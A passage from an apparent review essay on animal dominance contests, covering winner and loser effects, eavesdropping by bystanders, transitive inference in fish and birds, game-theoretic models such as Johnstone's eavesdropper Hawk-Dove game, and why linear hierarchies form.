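In this model, an animal learns only when both sides play Hawk. A fight is therefore valuable for what it teaches as well as for the prize, especially to a young animal that knows little about itself and has many contests ahead. In the earlier Hawk-Dove example, an animal that had never fought did equally well with either move. If it fights once and wins, it can get 1.65 per meeting instead of 1.2. If it loses, it can play Dove and still get 1.2. This alone makes the first fight worthwhile, and Fawcett and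 Johnstone found that inexperienced animals should be highly aggressive. A strong animal that loses early through bad luck may stop fighting and never find out that it is strong.

High initial aggression also makes losing affect young animals more than winning does. They already fight at almost every opportunity, so a win can't make them much bolder, but a loss can make them much more cautious. This is another reason a species might seem to have only a loser effect. It also implies that testing older animals could give a different result.

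The evidence on age is thin and mixed. In *Winner–loser effects overrule aggressiveness during the early stages of contests between pigs*, young pigs fought twice. When the second opponent had won its first fight, pigs that had lost their own first fight were more likely than pigs that had won theirs to escalate less than before. Earlier results had no such influence on whether a pig escalated more. This fits the prediction for young animals, but the study included no older pigs, so it cannot show a change with age. The same paper mentions that losing also influenced escalation more than winning did in crickets, whereas in killifish winning increased attacks more than losing reduced them.

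*Effects of age and experience on contest behavior in the burying beetle* varied age and social experience. It found very little sign of a winner or loser effect and no influence of age on the second contest. Only relative body size affected who won the first. With about 70 males, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it does not support the prediction. Perkes and Laskowski also point out that young animals are not consistently more aggressive than adults across species. Many do play-fight, however, which may teach them the same thing with little risk or effort.

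Animals might even follow past results that are unrelated to ability. *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* describes a model by Van Doorn and colleagues in which the animals always had identical ability. One stable outcome was a convention in which previous winners attacked more and previous losers less. The result of the first fight then works like the arbitrary signs that can settle a Hawk-Dove game. But the reverse convention, in which the loser of a fight takes the higher position, was also stable. Yan and colleagues found that, on average across species, winners tend to win again. Explanations based on ability account for that direction, whereas a pure convention leaves it to chance.

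### Losing as a reason to opt out

Leimar and McNamara doubt that real animals carry out full Bayesian calculations in a social group, where there is too much to keep track of. They prefer models in which animals follow simpler learning rules that evolution adjusts. The two approaches can still predict similar behaviour, because a good learning rule should come close to the Bayesian answer.

Leimar published a model of this kind in 2021, and Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, extended it. Their animals learn by reinforcement. Each has a tendency to act aggressively and an expectation of how rewarding an encounter will be. When an encounter turns out better or worse than expected, the animal adjusts both. Its tendency to attack a particular opponent has three parts:

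tendency to attack = f × (lesson from all opponents) + (1 − f) × (lesson about this opponent) + (what it can see of their relative ability)

The number f measures how far the animal generalises. If f is 0, a defeat teaches the animal to avoid only the opponent that beat it, and there is no loser effect. The higher f is, the more the animal applies what it learned to strangers. Explaining why winner and loser effects exist in this model therefore means finding out when selection favours a high f.

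Leimar and Bshary simulated 2,000 groups of eight competitors over thousands of generations. Fighting caused damage, and the weaker fighter took more of it. Damage reduced an animal's fighting ability in later contests and raised its risk of dying before it could breed. If a weak animal kept fighting, each fight could therefore make the next one more harmful. Without these effects, animals never stopped fighting and no hierarchy formed.

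The effects that evolved depended on how many offspring a low-ranked animal could have without fighting. Each group produced 16 offspring. In one case, the top animal took 20% of them, and all the survivors, including the top animal, shared the rest equally. If all eight animals survived, the top animal had 4.8 offspring and each of the others had 1.6. A weak animal had little chance of reaching the top and stood to lose 1.6 offspring if it died trying. Under these conditions, strong loser effects evolved, and the lowest-ranked animals fought less than the highest-ranked. Leimar and Bshary call this an opt-out loser effect because a few defeats lead a weak animal to stop competing for rank.

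If each step up in rank brings the same gain, even a weak animal can profit by beating one more opponent. With such rewards, low-ranked animals kept competing, and loser effects were considerably weaker. Leimar's 2021 model had used rewards of this kind. In that model, generalising too much also had a disadvantage, because very strong winner and loser effects slowed or prevented the formation of a hierarchy, especially in larger groups.

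When Leimar and Bshary matched the surviving simulated animals against new opponents of equal ability, the top-ranked animals showed a winner effect and the lower-ranked ones a noticeably stronger loser effect. This appears to conflict with Yan and colleagues' finding that the two effects are about equally strong on average. But the simulated animals had spent a whole season in a group, with up to ten contests against each of seven rivals, whereas most experiments on real animals use only one or two prior contests. A fairer comparison would test animals of known rank from established groups against strangers.

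The opt-out model can also explain why some species have only a strong loser effect, if their low-ranked members can breed without winning fights. Researchers have yet to test this by comparing species that differ in how much rank affects reproduction. But McDonald and Shizuka found that records of animal groups often contain pairs that never interact, and Leimar and Bshary think some of these may be low-ranked animals avoiding higher-ranked ones. If the model is right, such pairs should be most common in groups where the top animals take most of the contested matings and the others can still breed, and the order among the lowest ranks should be least clear in those groups.

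## What bystanders learn by watching fights

Winner and loser effects come only from an animal's own contests, but eavesdropping also lets an animal learn from contests between others. Most of the evidence for eavesdropping comes from small fish in tanks that an experimenter can divide with glass.

Two other processes look much like eavesdropping. The sight of a fight may arouse a bystander so that it attacks whichever animal it meets next, which biologists call priming. Or the bystander may learn nothing from the fight and judge its rival directly when they meet. *The Effects of Proportional Processing and Multiple Opponents on Contest Assessment* notes that male green swordtails, freshwater fish whose larger males tend to win, fight differently after merely seeing a future opponent outside any contest. A fight also changes the fighters. The winner may be bolder afterwards, and the loser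 may have torn fins or, in some cichlids, may have lost the black stripe on his face. A fish that did not see the fight could still react to these signs.

An opaque partition controls for both problems. Suppose one bystander watches A beat B through clear glass while another sits behind an opaque sheet, and both then meet A and B. If A is just bigger or bolder, both bystanders should be warier of A than of B. If the fight only aroused the first bystander, it should be more aggressive towards both fighters. Eavesdropping predicts that the bystander that saw the fight will distinguish winner from loser more sharply than the one that didn't. In *Social dominance modulates eavesdropping in zebrafish*, fish that could not see the fight showed no preference between the two fighters, so the fighters themselves gave no usable sign of the result. Among the fish that could see it, only dominant ones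 responded.

Fighters may also behave differently when they can see an audience, and Johnstone has modelled their incentive to do so. A one-way partition avoids this problem by letting the bystander watch the fighters without being seen.

Mock fights test whether the bystander responds to the result or to some quality of the fighters, such as vigour. In 2001, McGregor, Peake and Lampe arranged tanks so that two male Siamese fighting fish seemed to be displaying at each other, although each was displaying at something the bystander could not see. The bystanders still learned which male had apparently done better. *Effects of manipulated aggressive 'interactions' on bystanding male fighting fish, Betta splendens* (Peake, Matos and McGregor, 2006) also used manipulated encounters with this species.

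### Avoiding winners and attacking losers

The best-known experiment is also on fighting fish. Oliveira, McGregor and Latruffe reported in 1998 that a male that had watched two neighbours fight took longer to approach and display to the winner than to the loser. Males that had not seen the fight did not treat the two differently.

Earley and Dugatkin (2002) placed male swordtails behind clear, one-way or opaque partitions and then let them fight the males on the other side. Males that had watched were less likely to start, escalate or win a fight with the winner. They treated losers much as males that had seen nothing did, except that they were more reluctant to attack a loser that had persisted or escalated before giving up. Bystanders evidently learn more from a fight than who won. *Information and aggression in fishes* (2004) points out that the signals fish exchange generally reflect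 how far the fight has escalated.

The swordtails had learned mainly whom to avoid. Eavesdropping prevents fights when bystanders avoid winners, but adds them when bystanders seek out losers.

Paper wasps seem to learn about individual rivals by watching them fight. Tibbetts and her students let nest-founding queens watch other wasps fight through a clear partition and then meet the fighters. According to *Wasps Use Social Eavesdropping to Learn about Individual Rivals*, the watchers were less aggressive towards wasps that had started more aggression and received less, and more aggressive towards those that had received a lot or started little. Control trials ruled out priming, as well as winner and loser effects in the fighters.

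### Working out a result nobody has seen

A bystander that sees A beat B can predict how either would do against a third animal by transitive inference, which combines that result with the results of other contests, including the bystander's own. For example, if C has lost to B and then sees A beat B, C can infer that it would probably lose to A.

Paz-y-Miño and colleagues tested this in 2004 with pinyon jays, which live in large flocks. Some jays watched a stranger dominate a member of their own group that they knew outranked them. When they first met the stranger, they behaved more submissively than jays that had only seen it beat another unfamiliar bird. Both sets of jays had watched the stranger win, so the difference must come from knowing the bird that lost.

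Hens can do something similar after a single fight. *Transitive inference in animals* (Allen, 2006) describes an experiment by Beaugrand and colleagues in which hens watched a stranger fight a bird that dominated them. If the stranger won, the hens never attacked it and submitted at once if it attacked them. If the stranger lost, they were much more likely to attack and defeat it than hens with no information about it. Only the first response is transitive inference. A hen that knows the same bird beats both her and the stranger can't deduce whether she or the stranger is the better fighter. The stranger's defeat is still some evidence that it is weak, and the hens seem to have acted on that evidence.

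In *The use of multiple sources of social information in contest behavior*, Hotta, Takeyama and colleagues (2015) tried to separate transitive inference from the simpler effects in a group-living cichlid from Lake Tanganyika. Fish A beat fish B while C watched. A then fought C while B watched, and the researchers kept only the 12 of 17 trials in which C won. B and C, which had never fought, then faced each other through glass for ten minutes. In the first 30 seconds, B spent much less time than C rushing at the glass with its mouth open, and 11 of the 12 B fish behaved as if they had inferred that C outranked them.

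Separate trials gave evidence against a loser effect, because winners and losers from different fights did not differ when they met. They also gave evidence against plain eavesdropping, because fish that had watched a stranger win were no more cautious with it. But neither trial used a fish that, like B, had both just lost and watched a stranger win. Two weak effects that the separate trials missed might together have made B submissive. A better comparison would have B lose to A and then watch C beat a fourth fish that B had never met.

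Fish C showed no more aggression than strangers did, so there is no sign that it had worked out that it was superior. Hotta and colleagues say the same doubt applies to the hen and jay experiments. As with the swordtails, the clearest evidence is that bystanders learn when to give way.

Hotta and colleagues also propose that in highly social species, transitive inference replaces both plain eavesdropping and winner and loser effects. That seems too simple, because the cichlids that Lerena and colleagues tested also breed cooperatively in groups, and past wins and losses did affect their later contests. With 12 pairs, Hotta and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of ordinary size.

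### Five cichlids in a row

The most cited experiment on transitive inference in fish used longer chains. Grosenick, Clement and Fernald (2007), in *Fish can infer social rank by observation alone*, studied *Astatotilapia burtoni*, another cichlid from Lake Tanganyika. Males hold territories there in colonies of a few dozen to more than a hundred, and only territory holders breed. A male looking for a territory would benefit from knowing which holder he could beat.

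The researchers put a bystander in a central compartment with five rivals around him, matched for size and colour. They controlled who won each fight by moving one rival into another's compartment, where the intruder lost. The bystander saw A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat E. A loser's face stripe disappears during the fight but returns within minutes, so the researchers waited until all five looked like winners again. They then placed the bystander between two rivals he had never seen together and recorded which he approached first and how long he stayed near each. Earlier work had shown that males of this species spend more time near the rival they take to be weaker.

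B and D were the important pair because each had won once and lost once, so a bystander couldn't choose between them just by remembering who had lost. It could do that with A, which had won every fight the bystander saw, and E, which had lost every one. According to a Stanford University release, *Fish can determine their social rank by observation alone, study finds* (2007), almost all of the eight bystanders preferred E to A, and most preferred D to B. Fernald (2017), in *Cognitive skills and the evolution of social systems*, adds that control fish watched fights that implied no ranking.

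The experiment shows that the bystander could rank other males, which would help him choose an opponent once he had fought one of them. Despite the release's title, he did not learn his own rank, because he had never fought any of the five rivals and nothing he saw could place him among them. White and Gowan (2013), in *Brook trout use individual recognition and transitive inference to determine social rank*, extended this work to a river fish.

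### Reasoning or association

Psychologists had used the same five-item series for years with rats, pigeons and monkeys. They rewarded the animal for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then offered it B and D. Many species chose B. There are two simpler explanations for this choice than reasoning, although some researchers took it as proof that the animals reasoned.

One explanation is value transfer. B may gain some of A's value because it appeared alongside A, which was always rewarded. Zentall and Sherburne trained pigeons on two pairs, AB and CD. Pecking A always brought food, pecking C brought it half the time, and pecking B or D never did. These pairs don't imply an order between B and D, yet the pigeons tended to choose B over D. The other explanation comes from De Lillo and colleagues, who trained a small artificial neural network with a simple error-correcting rule.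 The network also chose B over D, although it had no stored ranking.

Value transfer could also explain the cichlids' choice. They had seen B with A, the constant winner, and D with E, the constant loser. A series of seven, A to G, would be a harder test because the middle items C and E have neighbours with equally mixed records. Allen notes that Bond and colleagues have trained pinyon jays and scrub jays on seven items, although it took hundreds of exposures. An associationist could still argue that B gains value from A and passes some of it to C.

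Those who argue that animals reason have two better replies. First, monkeys trained on triples, such as two copies of A with one of B, later chose correctly among B, C and D, and De Lillo and colleagues knew of no network that could handle both pairs and triples. Second, a pigeon may need months to learn four pairs of arbitrary symbols, while a hen can learn from one fight. Seyfarth and Cheney point out that a baboon troop of 80 contains 3,160 pairs, and that its members quickly adjust when two animals swap ranks. Allen concludes that researchers should not accept an associative explanation by default just because someone can construct one.

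The difference between the two explanations matters less for settling disputes than this argument implies. Under value transfer, a bystander rates an animal that lost to a champion above one that lost to a mediocre opponent. This is usually right, because losing to a champion is weaker evidence of being a poor fighter. A bystander could therefore defer to the right opponents without storing a ranking. The difference would show mainly in long chains, where transferred value fades, unlike a stored ranking.

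### What inference can save

Ten animals form 45 pairs, so it takes 45 fights for every pair to find out directly which animal is stronger. But if the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and so on down to the tenth, those nine results determine the whole linear order. The other 36 results follow by transitive inference, which makes 80% of the fights unnecessary.

This best case requires every animal to learn all nine results, the better fighter to win each time, and the nine fights to be between neighbours in a ranking that no animal knows yet. If pairs instead meet in random order and fight only when earlier results do not already imply the winner, neighbours in the ranking must still fight, because no chain of other results can connect them. Many other pairs will also fight because they meet before such a chain exists. On average, about 25 of the 45 pairs end up fighting,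 so animals that see every fight and draw every possible inference avoid a little under half of the fights.

In a group of ten, nine fights against one well-known animal reveal less about the hierarchy than nine fights between neighbours in rank. If every other animal fights the one ranked fifth, the results separate the four above it from the five below it. A bystander can then infer 20 relationships in addition to the nine it saw directly, but 16 pairs remain undecided.

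### When transitive inference evolves

In 2003, Nakamaru and Sasaki used the Hawk-Dove game, with players of unequal strength, to study when natural selection would favour transitive inference. One type of player remembers only its own contests, and plays Hawk against an opponent it has usually beaten and Dove against one it has usually lost to. A second type does the same, but when it has no record against an opponent, it judges their relative strength from contests each has had with a third animal. Players of either type that still can't judge an opponent play Hawk with probability V/C, the stable mix of the basic game.

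Direct memory did better when the cost of losing (C) was only slightly higher than the value of the prize (V), and transitive inference did better when C was much higher. The reason is that a player in these models can also win without a fight, by attacking when the other yields. When V = 4 and C = 5, two players that know nothing about each other both attack in 64% of meetings, and exactly one attacks in 32%. Two-thirds of wins therefore come from real fights and give information about strength. When C rises to 30, both attack in only 1.8% of meetings and exactly one attacks in 23%, so just one win in fourteen comes from a fight. The rest depend only on who happened to attack. Transitive inference from these wins reveals little about who is stronger, but it quickly gives the group an agreed order of who yields to whom, which matters more when losing a fight does great harm.

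Keeping track of every pair is demanding, however, since a group of 50 has 1,225 pairs. In *Heuristics Facilitates the Evolution of Transitive Inference and Social Hierarchy* (2023), Doi and Nakamaru simulated players that each follow only a few "reference members" of the group and make inferences through them. All players of the same type share some reference members, and the rest are private. Players remember the last 14 contests they know of, and each pair meets about twice in a generation. The researchers set C at 30 and ran groups of 10 to 50 for 10,000 generations, 50 times each, starting with players that had no memory.

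Types that used the shortcut usually took over, and the most successful shared all their reference members. Sharing references mattered more than having many of them, as four shared references worked better than eight of which only two were shared. Suppose A and B have never met, but E has beaten A and lost to B. If both judge by E's results, both conclude that B ranks higher, so B attacks and A yields. If A instead judges by the results of F, which has lost to A and beaten B, then A also expects to win, and the two fight.

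A handful of references was enough because memory was limited. In groups of 35, players that followed all the members did no better than players that followed four, six or eight, because a memory of 14 contests could not cover more of them properly. With unlimited memory, groups that used more references reached agreement faster. In an earlier model (2018), Doi and Nakamaru found that a short memory could even be an advantage, because a group that forgets an accidental order has a chance to form one that fits its members' real strength.

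The result weakened in groups of about 30 or more, where players that relied only on their own contests won some of the runs again. Transitive inference helps a player only if enough others draw the same conclusions, so a rare player that uses it gains little. In groups of 40, whichever of the two types was already common kept out the other. The model therefore explains how transitive inference could persist in a large group better than how it could start there.

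Doi and Nakamaru also leave open how animals would come to share their references. Fernald describes a behavior that might explain it in *A. burtoni*, where lower-ranked males watch the dominant ones closely. If every male in a colony watches the same few territory holders, they will all have seen the same fights.

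## How an audience changes the incentive to fight

An animal that wins a fight in front of an audience gains more than the prize, because animals that saw it win will give way to it later. Bystanders can also use what they saw to keep away from the winner, which on its own might reduce fighting. But in a model that the Cambridge biologist Rufus Johnstone published in 2001, fights were more common among animals that watched each other than among animals that didn't.

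### Johnstone's model

Johnstone added a third strategy, the eavesdropper, to the Hawk-Dove game. Hawks always attack and Doves never do. An eavesdropper knows how its opponent's last contest ended, and plays Dove against a winner and Hawk against a loser. No two players meet twice. When two Doves meet, one of them, chosen at random, gets the whole prize, so every contest has a winner.

All the players fight equally well, but Hawks win more often than the others, so a win suggests that a player is a Hawk. *Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) gives formulas for the stable mix of the three strategies. With V = 4 and C = 10, as before, the mix is 40% Hawks, 46% eavesdroppers and 14% Doves. In this mix, 74% of Hawks have won their last contest, compared with 42% of eavesdroppers and 9% of Doves. Hawks therefore make up 59%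 of recent winners and 21% of recent losers, so an eavesdropper that yields to winners avoids fighting most Hawks.

The same formulas show how much a reputation is worth. After a win, a Hawk's next opponent will yield if it is an eavesdropper or a Dove, which is 60% of the time. After a loss, only the Doves yield. The Hawk's average payoff in its next meeting is therefore:

after a win: 0.60 × 4 − 0.40 × 3 = 1.2

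after a loss: 0.14 × 4 − 0.86 × 3 = −2.0

So a win adds 3.2 to the Hawk's expected payoff from its next meeting. It also raises the Hawk's chance of winning that meeting from 57% to 80%, and a second win would help it in the meeting after that. Over all later meetings, the benefit totals about 4.1, slightly more than the prize. In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*, Johnstone writes that a good reputation "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource".

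### More attacks, but fewer fights than the attacks imply

Half of all players lost their last contest, so eavesdroppers attack in half their meetings. Their attacks and those of the Hawks bring the share of Hawk moves to 63%, up from 40% in the basic game. If these moves were paired at random, 39.5% of meetings would turn into fights, but only 32.6% do, because eavesdroppers yield to most of the Hawks they meet.

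For a given level of aggression, eavesdropping prevents some fights. But the population is so much more aggressive with eavesdropping that fights are still twice as common as in the basic game, where they occur in 16% of meetings. The average payoff per meeting falls from 1.2 to 0.37.

The size of the increase depends on how harmful fights are compared with the value of the prize:

| V divided by C | Eavesdroppers in the population | Fights without eavesdroppers | Fights with eavesdroppers | Fights if the same moves met at random |
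|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 6% | 17% | 25% |
| 0.40 | 46% | 16% | 33% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 21% | 56% | 72% | 73% |

Eavesdroppers are most common when the harm from an injury is four times the value of the prize. They never take over completely, because they do best when they are rare. According to Scientific American, they benefit from predicting what others will do, but other eavesdroppers are hard to predict.

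The share of pure Hawks is V/C with or without eavesdroppers. The extra attacks come from eavesdroppers, which replace Doves and attack recent losers. Reputation keeps the Hawks from declining as their opponents become more aggressive. If opponents attacked Hawks as often as they attack the average player, a Hawk would lose 0.4 per meeting and Doves would do better. But opponents attack a Hawk in only 52% of its meetings, because it has usually just won, and a Dove in 81%, because it has usually just lost.

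The result therefore depends on eavesdroppers attacking every recent loser. Hens and paper wasps tend to attack losers, but Earley and Dugatkin's swordtails mostly just avoided winners. A population that behaved like the swordtails would get the benefit of avoiding winners without most of the extra attacks.

### When a win reveals strength

Johnstone's players win or lose their fights by chance. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2007), in *Social Eavesdropping*, instead gave each animal a strength between 0 and 1 and made the stronger animal win every fight. An animal knows its own strength but not its opponent's, and it attacks only if its strength is above a threshold. Fighting harms both animals, and in most versions of the model it harms them more when they are evenly matched, because they then need longer to find out which is stronger.

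The arithmetic is simplest when every fight costs the same. Let c be that cost divided by the value of the prize. If two animals that both hold back get half the value each, the share of animals strong enough to attack a stranger is:

1 ÷ (1 + 2c)

The share that would attack an opponent they have seen win, after winning a fight themselves, is:

1 ÷ [(1 + 2c) × (1 + 4c)]

If a fight harms each animal as much as the prize would benefit it (c = 1), one animal in three will attack a stranger, but only one in fifteen will attack a winner. This is the opposite of Johnstone's conclusion, and Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt attribute the difference to variation in strength. When animals vary in strength, a winner is probably strong, so a weaker animal has more to fear from attacking it. The effect disappears when the animals hardly differ in strength.

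Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt derived this result for groups of three animals, all strong enough to attack a stranger. Two animals fight while the third watches. The watcher then fights the loser while the first winner looks on. The last contest is between the first winner and the watcher. If the watcher lost its own fight, it should always yield, because the first winner beat the animal that beat it. If it won, the two fight only when both are above the higher threshold.

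When the harm from every fight equals the value of the prize, the last contest turns into a fight in only about 7% of groups. Groups therefore average about 2.1 fights, compared with three if the animals ignored what they had seen.

The watcher that yields behaves as if it had used transitive inference, although the model does not assume it has this ability. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt suggest that eavesdropping could be how transitive inference first evolves, which was hard to explain in large groups with Doi and Nakamaru's model. Their suggestion depends on the stronger animal always winning, so that the watcher is certain to lose the last contest. They expect eavesdropping to have a smaller effect if weaker animals sometimes win.

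The two models differ in more than whether strength varies. In the groups of three, the first two fights always take place, and an audience can only reduce an animal's willingness to fight or leave it unchanged. This model shows that bystanders should avoid winners when wins reveal strength, but it can't show whether animals would start more fights to gain a reputation. That would require a model in which strength varies and the animals decide whether to have the first fight. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt mention a 2003 model by McElreath in which reputation also tended to reduce fighting.

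### When opponents are relatives

Baker and colleagues kept Johnstone's assumption that fighters are equal but changed who meets whom. Animals that stay near their birthplace often meet relatives, which tend to have inherited the same strategy. The model represents this tendency with relatedness, r, which runs from 0, when players meet at random, to 1, when both players always have the same strategy.

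Relatedness discourages fighting even without eavesdroppers, because it makes Hawks more likely to meet and injure each other. With V = 4 and C = 10, Doves take over the population in the basic game once r reaches 0.29, and fighting stops. Eavesdroppers can bring fighting back. At r = 0.5, a rare eavesdropper does better than the Doves because it takes the whole prize from any Dove that lost its last contest. The population settles at about 31% eavesdroppers, and about 3% of meetings become fights. Above roughly r = 0.57, eavesdroppers meet each other too often to survive among Doves, and fighting stops again.

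Baker and colleagues did find some conditions in which eavesdropping reduces fighting. The value of the prize (V) must be nearly as high as the cost of an injury (C), relatedness must be moderate, and eavesdroppers must often be wrong about whether an opponent won its last contest. When V is close to C, the basic game contains many Hawks, which attack every time. Eavesdroppers that are often wrong attack almost at random, in about half their meetings, so fights become rarer when they replace some of the Hawks. Accurate information about past contests contributes little to this decline.

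This exception also depends on how animals inherit their strategies. In Johnstone's model, each genetic type always produces the same strategy. Baker and colleagues also tried a version in which one type produces Hawks, Doves and eavesdroppers in inherited proportions. In that version, eavesdropping always increased fighting, although the increase shrank towards zero as eavesdroppers became less accurate. The two versions agree when r is 0. Baker and colleagues propose repeating Earley and Dugatkin's swordtail experiment with fish of different relatedness. This would test their prediction that eavesdropping is usually most common at intermediate values of r, but it would not show whether the fish fight more overall.

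### Do animals fight differently when others watch?

In Johnstone's model, strategies evolve over many generations, and players do not adjust to whether anyone is watching. A short experiment therefore can't test the model's main prediction about the number of fights, but it can test the incentive behind that prediction. If a reputation for winning deters future opponents, and animals can tell when they have an audience, they should fight harder in front of possible rivals.

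Desjardins, Hofmann and Fernald (2012), in *Social Context Influences Aggressive and Courtship Behavior in a Cichlid Fish*, tested this in *Astatotilapia burtoni*, the species that had ranked five rivals after watching them fight. They put two territorial males of equal size in neighbouring compartments separated by a clear barrier, and let them threaten each other for 20 minutes in front of different audiences. The analysis used one male from each of 15 pairs.

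The males bit and rammed each other less when a male four times their size was watching, and more when a female ready to spawn was watching. Neither a male of their own size nor a smaller one made a detectable difference to biting and ramming, but the males made fewer threatening displays when the watcher was their own size. This counts against the idea that they were trying to impress rivals, since a reputation might deter a male of equal size from fighting them later. However, with only 15 pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate increase.

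The males may have been less aggressive in front of a much larger male simply because he might attack them. Desjardins and colleagues found similar behaviour in four groups, each with ten males and ten females. Subordinate males chased other fish and courted females mainly while the dominant male was inside his shelter. When he came out, he attacked within seconds but did not single out the males that had just been aggressive, apparently because he hadn't seen what they were doing. The subordinates seem to have been avoiding a dangerous observer, which they could do without caring about their reputation for winning.

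Territory holders have more reason to want a fierce reputation, since any male nearby may become an intruder. *Audience Effects in Territorial Defense of Male Cichlid Fish* describes an experiment in which males bit an intruder more often when an audience was behind a glass partition. The comparison involved about two dozen males and only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.041). A similar comparison for the number of displays just missed it (P = 0.063). The increase in biting fits Johnstone's idea but needs to be confirmed in a larger experiment.

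Female audiences have a more consistent effect on fighting males. In *Heaven It's My Wife!*, an experiment on canaries, paired males competing for food were more aggressive when a female was watching. The paper cites the same result in guppies and field crickets, and *A community context for aggression?*, a paper on two species of tit, lists further cases. A female audience can also increase some forms of aggression while reducing others. According to *Audience Effect Alters Male Mating Preferences in Zebra Finches*, male Siamese fighting fish watched by a female make more of the conspicuous displays they also use in courtship and fewer of those they direct only at males.

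A male that fights harder in front of a female may be trying to attract her or keep her. This benefit differs from the one in Johnstone's model, because a female can choose a mate without competing with him. It isn't certain that winning helps, since an earlier experiment found that female canaries preferred males they had seen lose. *Heaven It's My Wife!* suggests that those females, which had to choose immediately after the fight, were avoiding an agitated male rather than showing a mate preference.

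Members of an audience may also intervene in a fight, which none of the three models allows for. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* cites work on low-ranking chimpanzees, which exaggerate their distress calls when an animal that outranks their attacker is within earshot. Such a victim gains by appearing badly beaten, whereas in Johnstone's model appearing beaten can only invite further attacks.

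A reputation for aggression can also harm the animal that has it. Neighbouring male song sparrows usually restrain their aggression towards each other once they have settled their boundaries, which saves both from constant disputes. *Indirect reciprocity: song sparrows distrust aggressive neighbours* reports that territory owners eavesdrop on their neighbours and trust the aggressive ones less. A sparrow that attacks one neighbour may therefore face more aggression from another, whereas a winner in Johnstone's model only gains from being seen.

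## How single outcomes build a ranking

Animals settle who gives way to whom one pair at a time, yet the results usually form a single ranking. This is surprising because they could also form cycles, like the one among three of the Chicago hens. To explain why such cycles are rare, biologists have pointed to differences in fighting ability, winner and loser effects, and what animals know about each other's contests.

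### The odds against a linear hierarchy

Suppose a coin toss decided which member of each pair came out on top. With two possible results for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs in a group of n animals, there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) equally likely combinations. Only n! of these are linear, one for each order in which the animals could stand from top to bottom. The chance of a linear hierarchy is therefore:

P(linear) = n! ÷ 2^(n(n − 1)/2)

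This gives a 75% chance of a linear hierarchy for three animals, 37.5% for four, 2.2% for six and about one in ten million for ten. Yet Chase and Lindquist note in *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (2016) that researchers often find linear hierarchies in groups of up to eight or ten, in animals from insects to human children. They leave out elephants, hyenas and dolphins, whose alliances make rank more complicated. *DomArchive* (Strauss, DeCasien and colleagues, 2022), a collection of a century of dominance records, mentions a study of 31 willow tit flocks, over 90% of which had linear hierarchies.

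Perfect order is a strict test for a large group, so researchers also count cycles among triads, or sets of three animals. The results within a triad can combine in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a quarter of all triads would be cyclic if coin tosses decided the contests. The flock of 13 Chicago hens contained 286 triads. About 72 would have been cyclic by chance, but only one was.

### Differences in fighting ability

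In 1951 the mathematical biologist H. G. Landau showed that modest differences in fighting ability are not enough to explain a linear hierarchy. Differences that existed before the animals met would explain one, with the best fighter at the top and the worst at the bottom, if the better fighter always won.

Suppose the better fighter in each pair wins with probability p. In a triad, a cycle can form in two ways. The worst fighter may beat the best while the other two results go as expected, which has probability p²(1 − p). Or the best may beat the worst while the other two results are upsets, which has probability p(1 − p)². The total probability of a cycle is p(1 − p).

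If the better hen in each pair has a 50% chance of winning, a quarter of triads are expected to be cyclic. Raising that chance to 70% lowers the share to 21%, or about 60 cycles among the 13 hens. At 90%, there would still be about 26 cycles. The better hen would have to win in 99.6% of pairs for the expected number to fall to one.

Real pairs vary more than this, since the best fighter in a group beats the worst more reliably than it beats the second best. But van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022) explain in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* that most animals have close to average ability, and that the gaps between them shrink as a group grows. Cycles should therefore still be common among the average fighters in a large group.

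Chase, Tovey and Murch (2003), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, compared how much ability matters in pairs and in groups. They let pairs of cichlids establish dominance, separated the fish for two weeks so that they would forget each other, and then reunited them. According to Chase and Lindquist, the same fish dominated both times in 94% of pairs. When the researchers did the same with groups of four, the same fish dominated in only 75% of the pairs within the groups, and 73% of the groups formed a different hierarchy the second time, with two, three or all four fish changing rank.

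If the pairs within groups had been as consistent as isolated pairs, and independent of one another, about 69% of the groups would have kept the same order (0.94⁶), but only 27% did. Random ranks would have repeated in about 4% of groups (1 in 24), so ability had some influence, but much less than in isolated pairs.

Even the 94% may overstate the role of ability, because two weeks may be long enough for a fish to forget its opponent but too short for the effects of losing to wear off. In Lan and Hsu's killifish, a loss still affected behaviour a month later.

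Animals can also bring other advantages into a group. Strauss and colleagues mention that spotted hyenas and many Old World monkeys inherit rank from their mothers. This kind of inheritance can produce a linear hierarchy even if rank doesn't match fighting ability, but it can't explain the order among hens or cichlids that have just met.

### Rankings among equal animals

According to *A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation*, Landau's hierarchies resembled natural ones only when he also let past results influence later contests. Later models started with identical animals to test whether winner and loser effects could create a ranking on their own.

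In Lee Dugatkin's 1997 model, four animals start with the same fighting ability, F. A win multiplies an animal's F by (1 + W) and a loss multiplies it by (1 − L). If two animals fight, the chance that the first one wins is its share of their combined ability:

P(first animal wins) = F₁ ÷ (F₁ + F₂)

Suppose each animal starts at 10 and W is 0.4. One win raises an animal to 14, which gives it a 58% chance of beating an opponent still at 10. A second win raises that chance to 66%, and a third to 73%. Small early differences, which may be due to luck alone, therefore tend to grow.

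An animal in this model retreats if its own ability, divided by its opponent's, falls below a threshold. It keeps track of its own ability but knows only the value its opponents started with. The resulting hierarchy depends on which effects are present:

| Effects in the model | Resulting hierarchy |
|---|---|
| Winner effect only | Linear, with all four positions clear |
| Loser effect only | Only the top position clear |
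| Both | The top position clear, and sometimes the second |

The loser effect leaves the lower ranks unclear. Suppose the threshold is 1, so an animal that loses once retreats from every later opponent. In a group of four, once three animals have lost, only one is still willing to fight, so it ranks first. When two of the others meet, both retreat, and no order forms between them.

With only a winner effect, no animal's ability ever falls, so with the same threshold no animal retreats. The order is clear because some animals win more often, but the losers keep fighting. Drews's definition requires losers to yield by default, so these are not dominance relationships.

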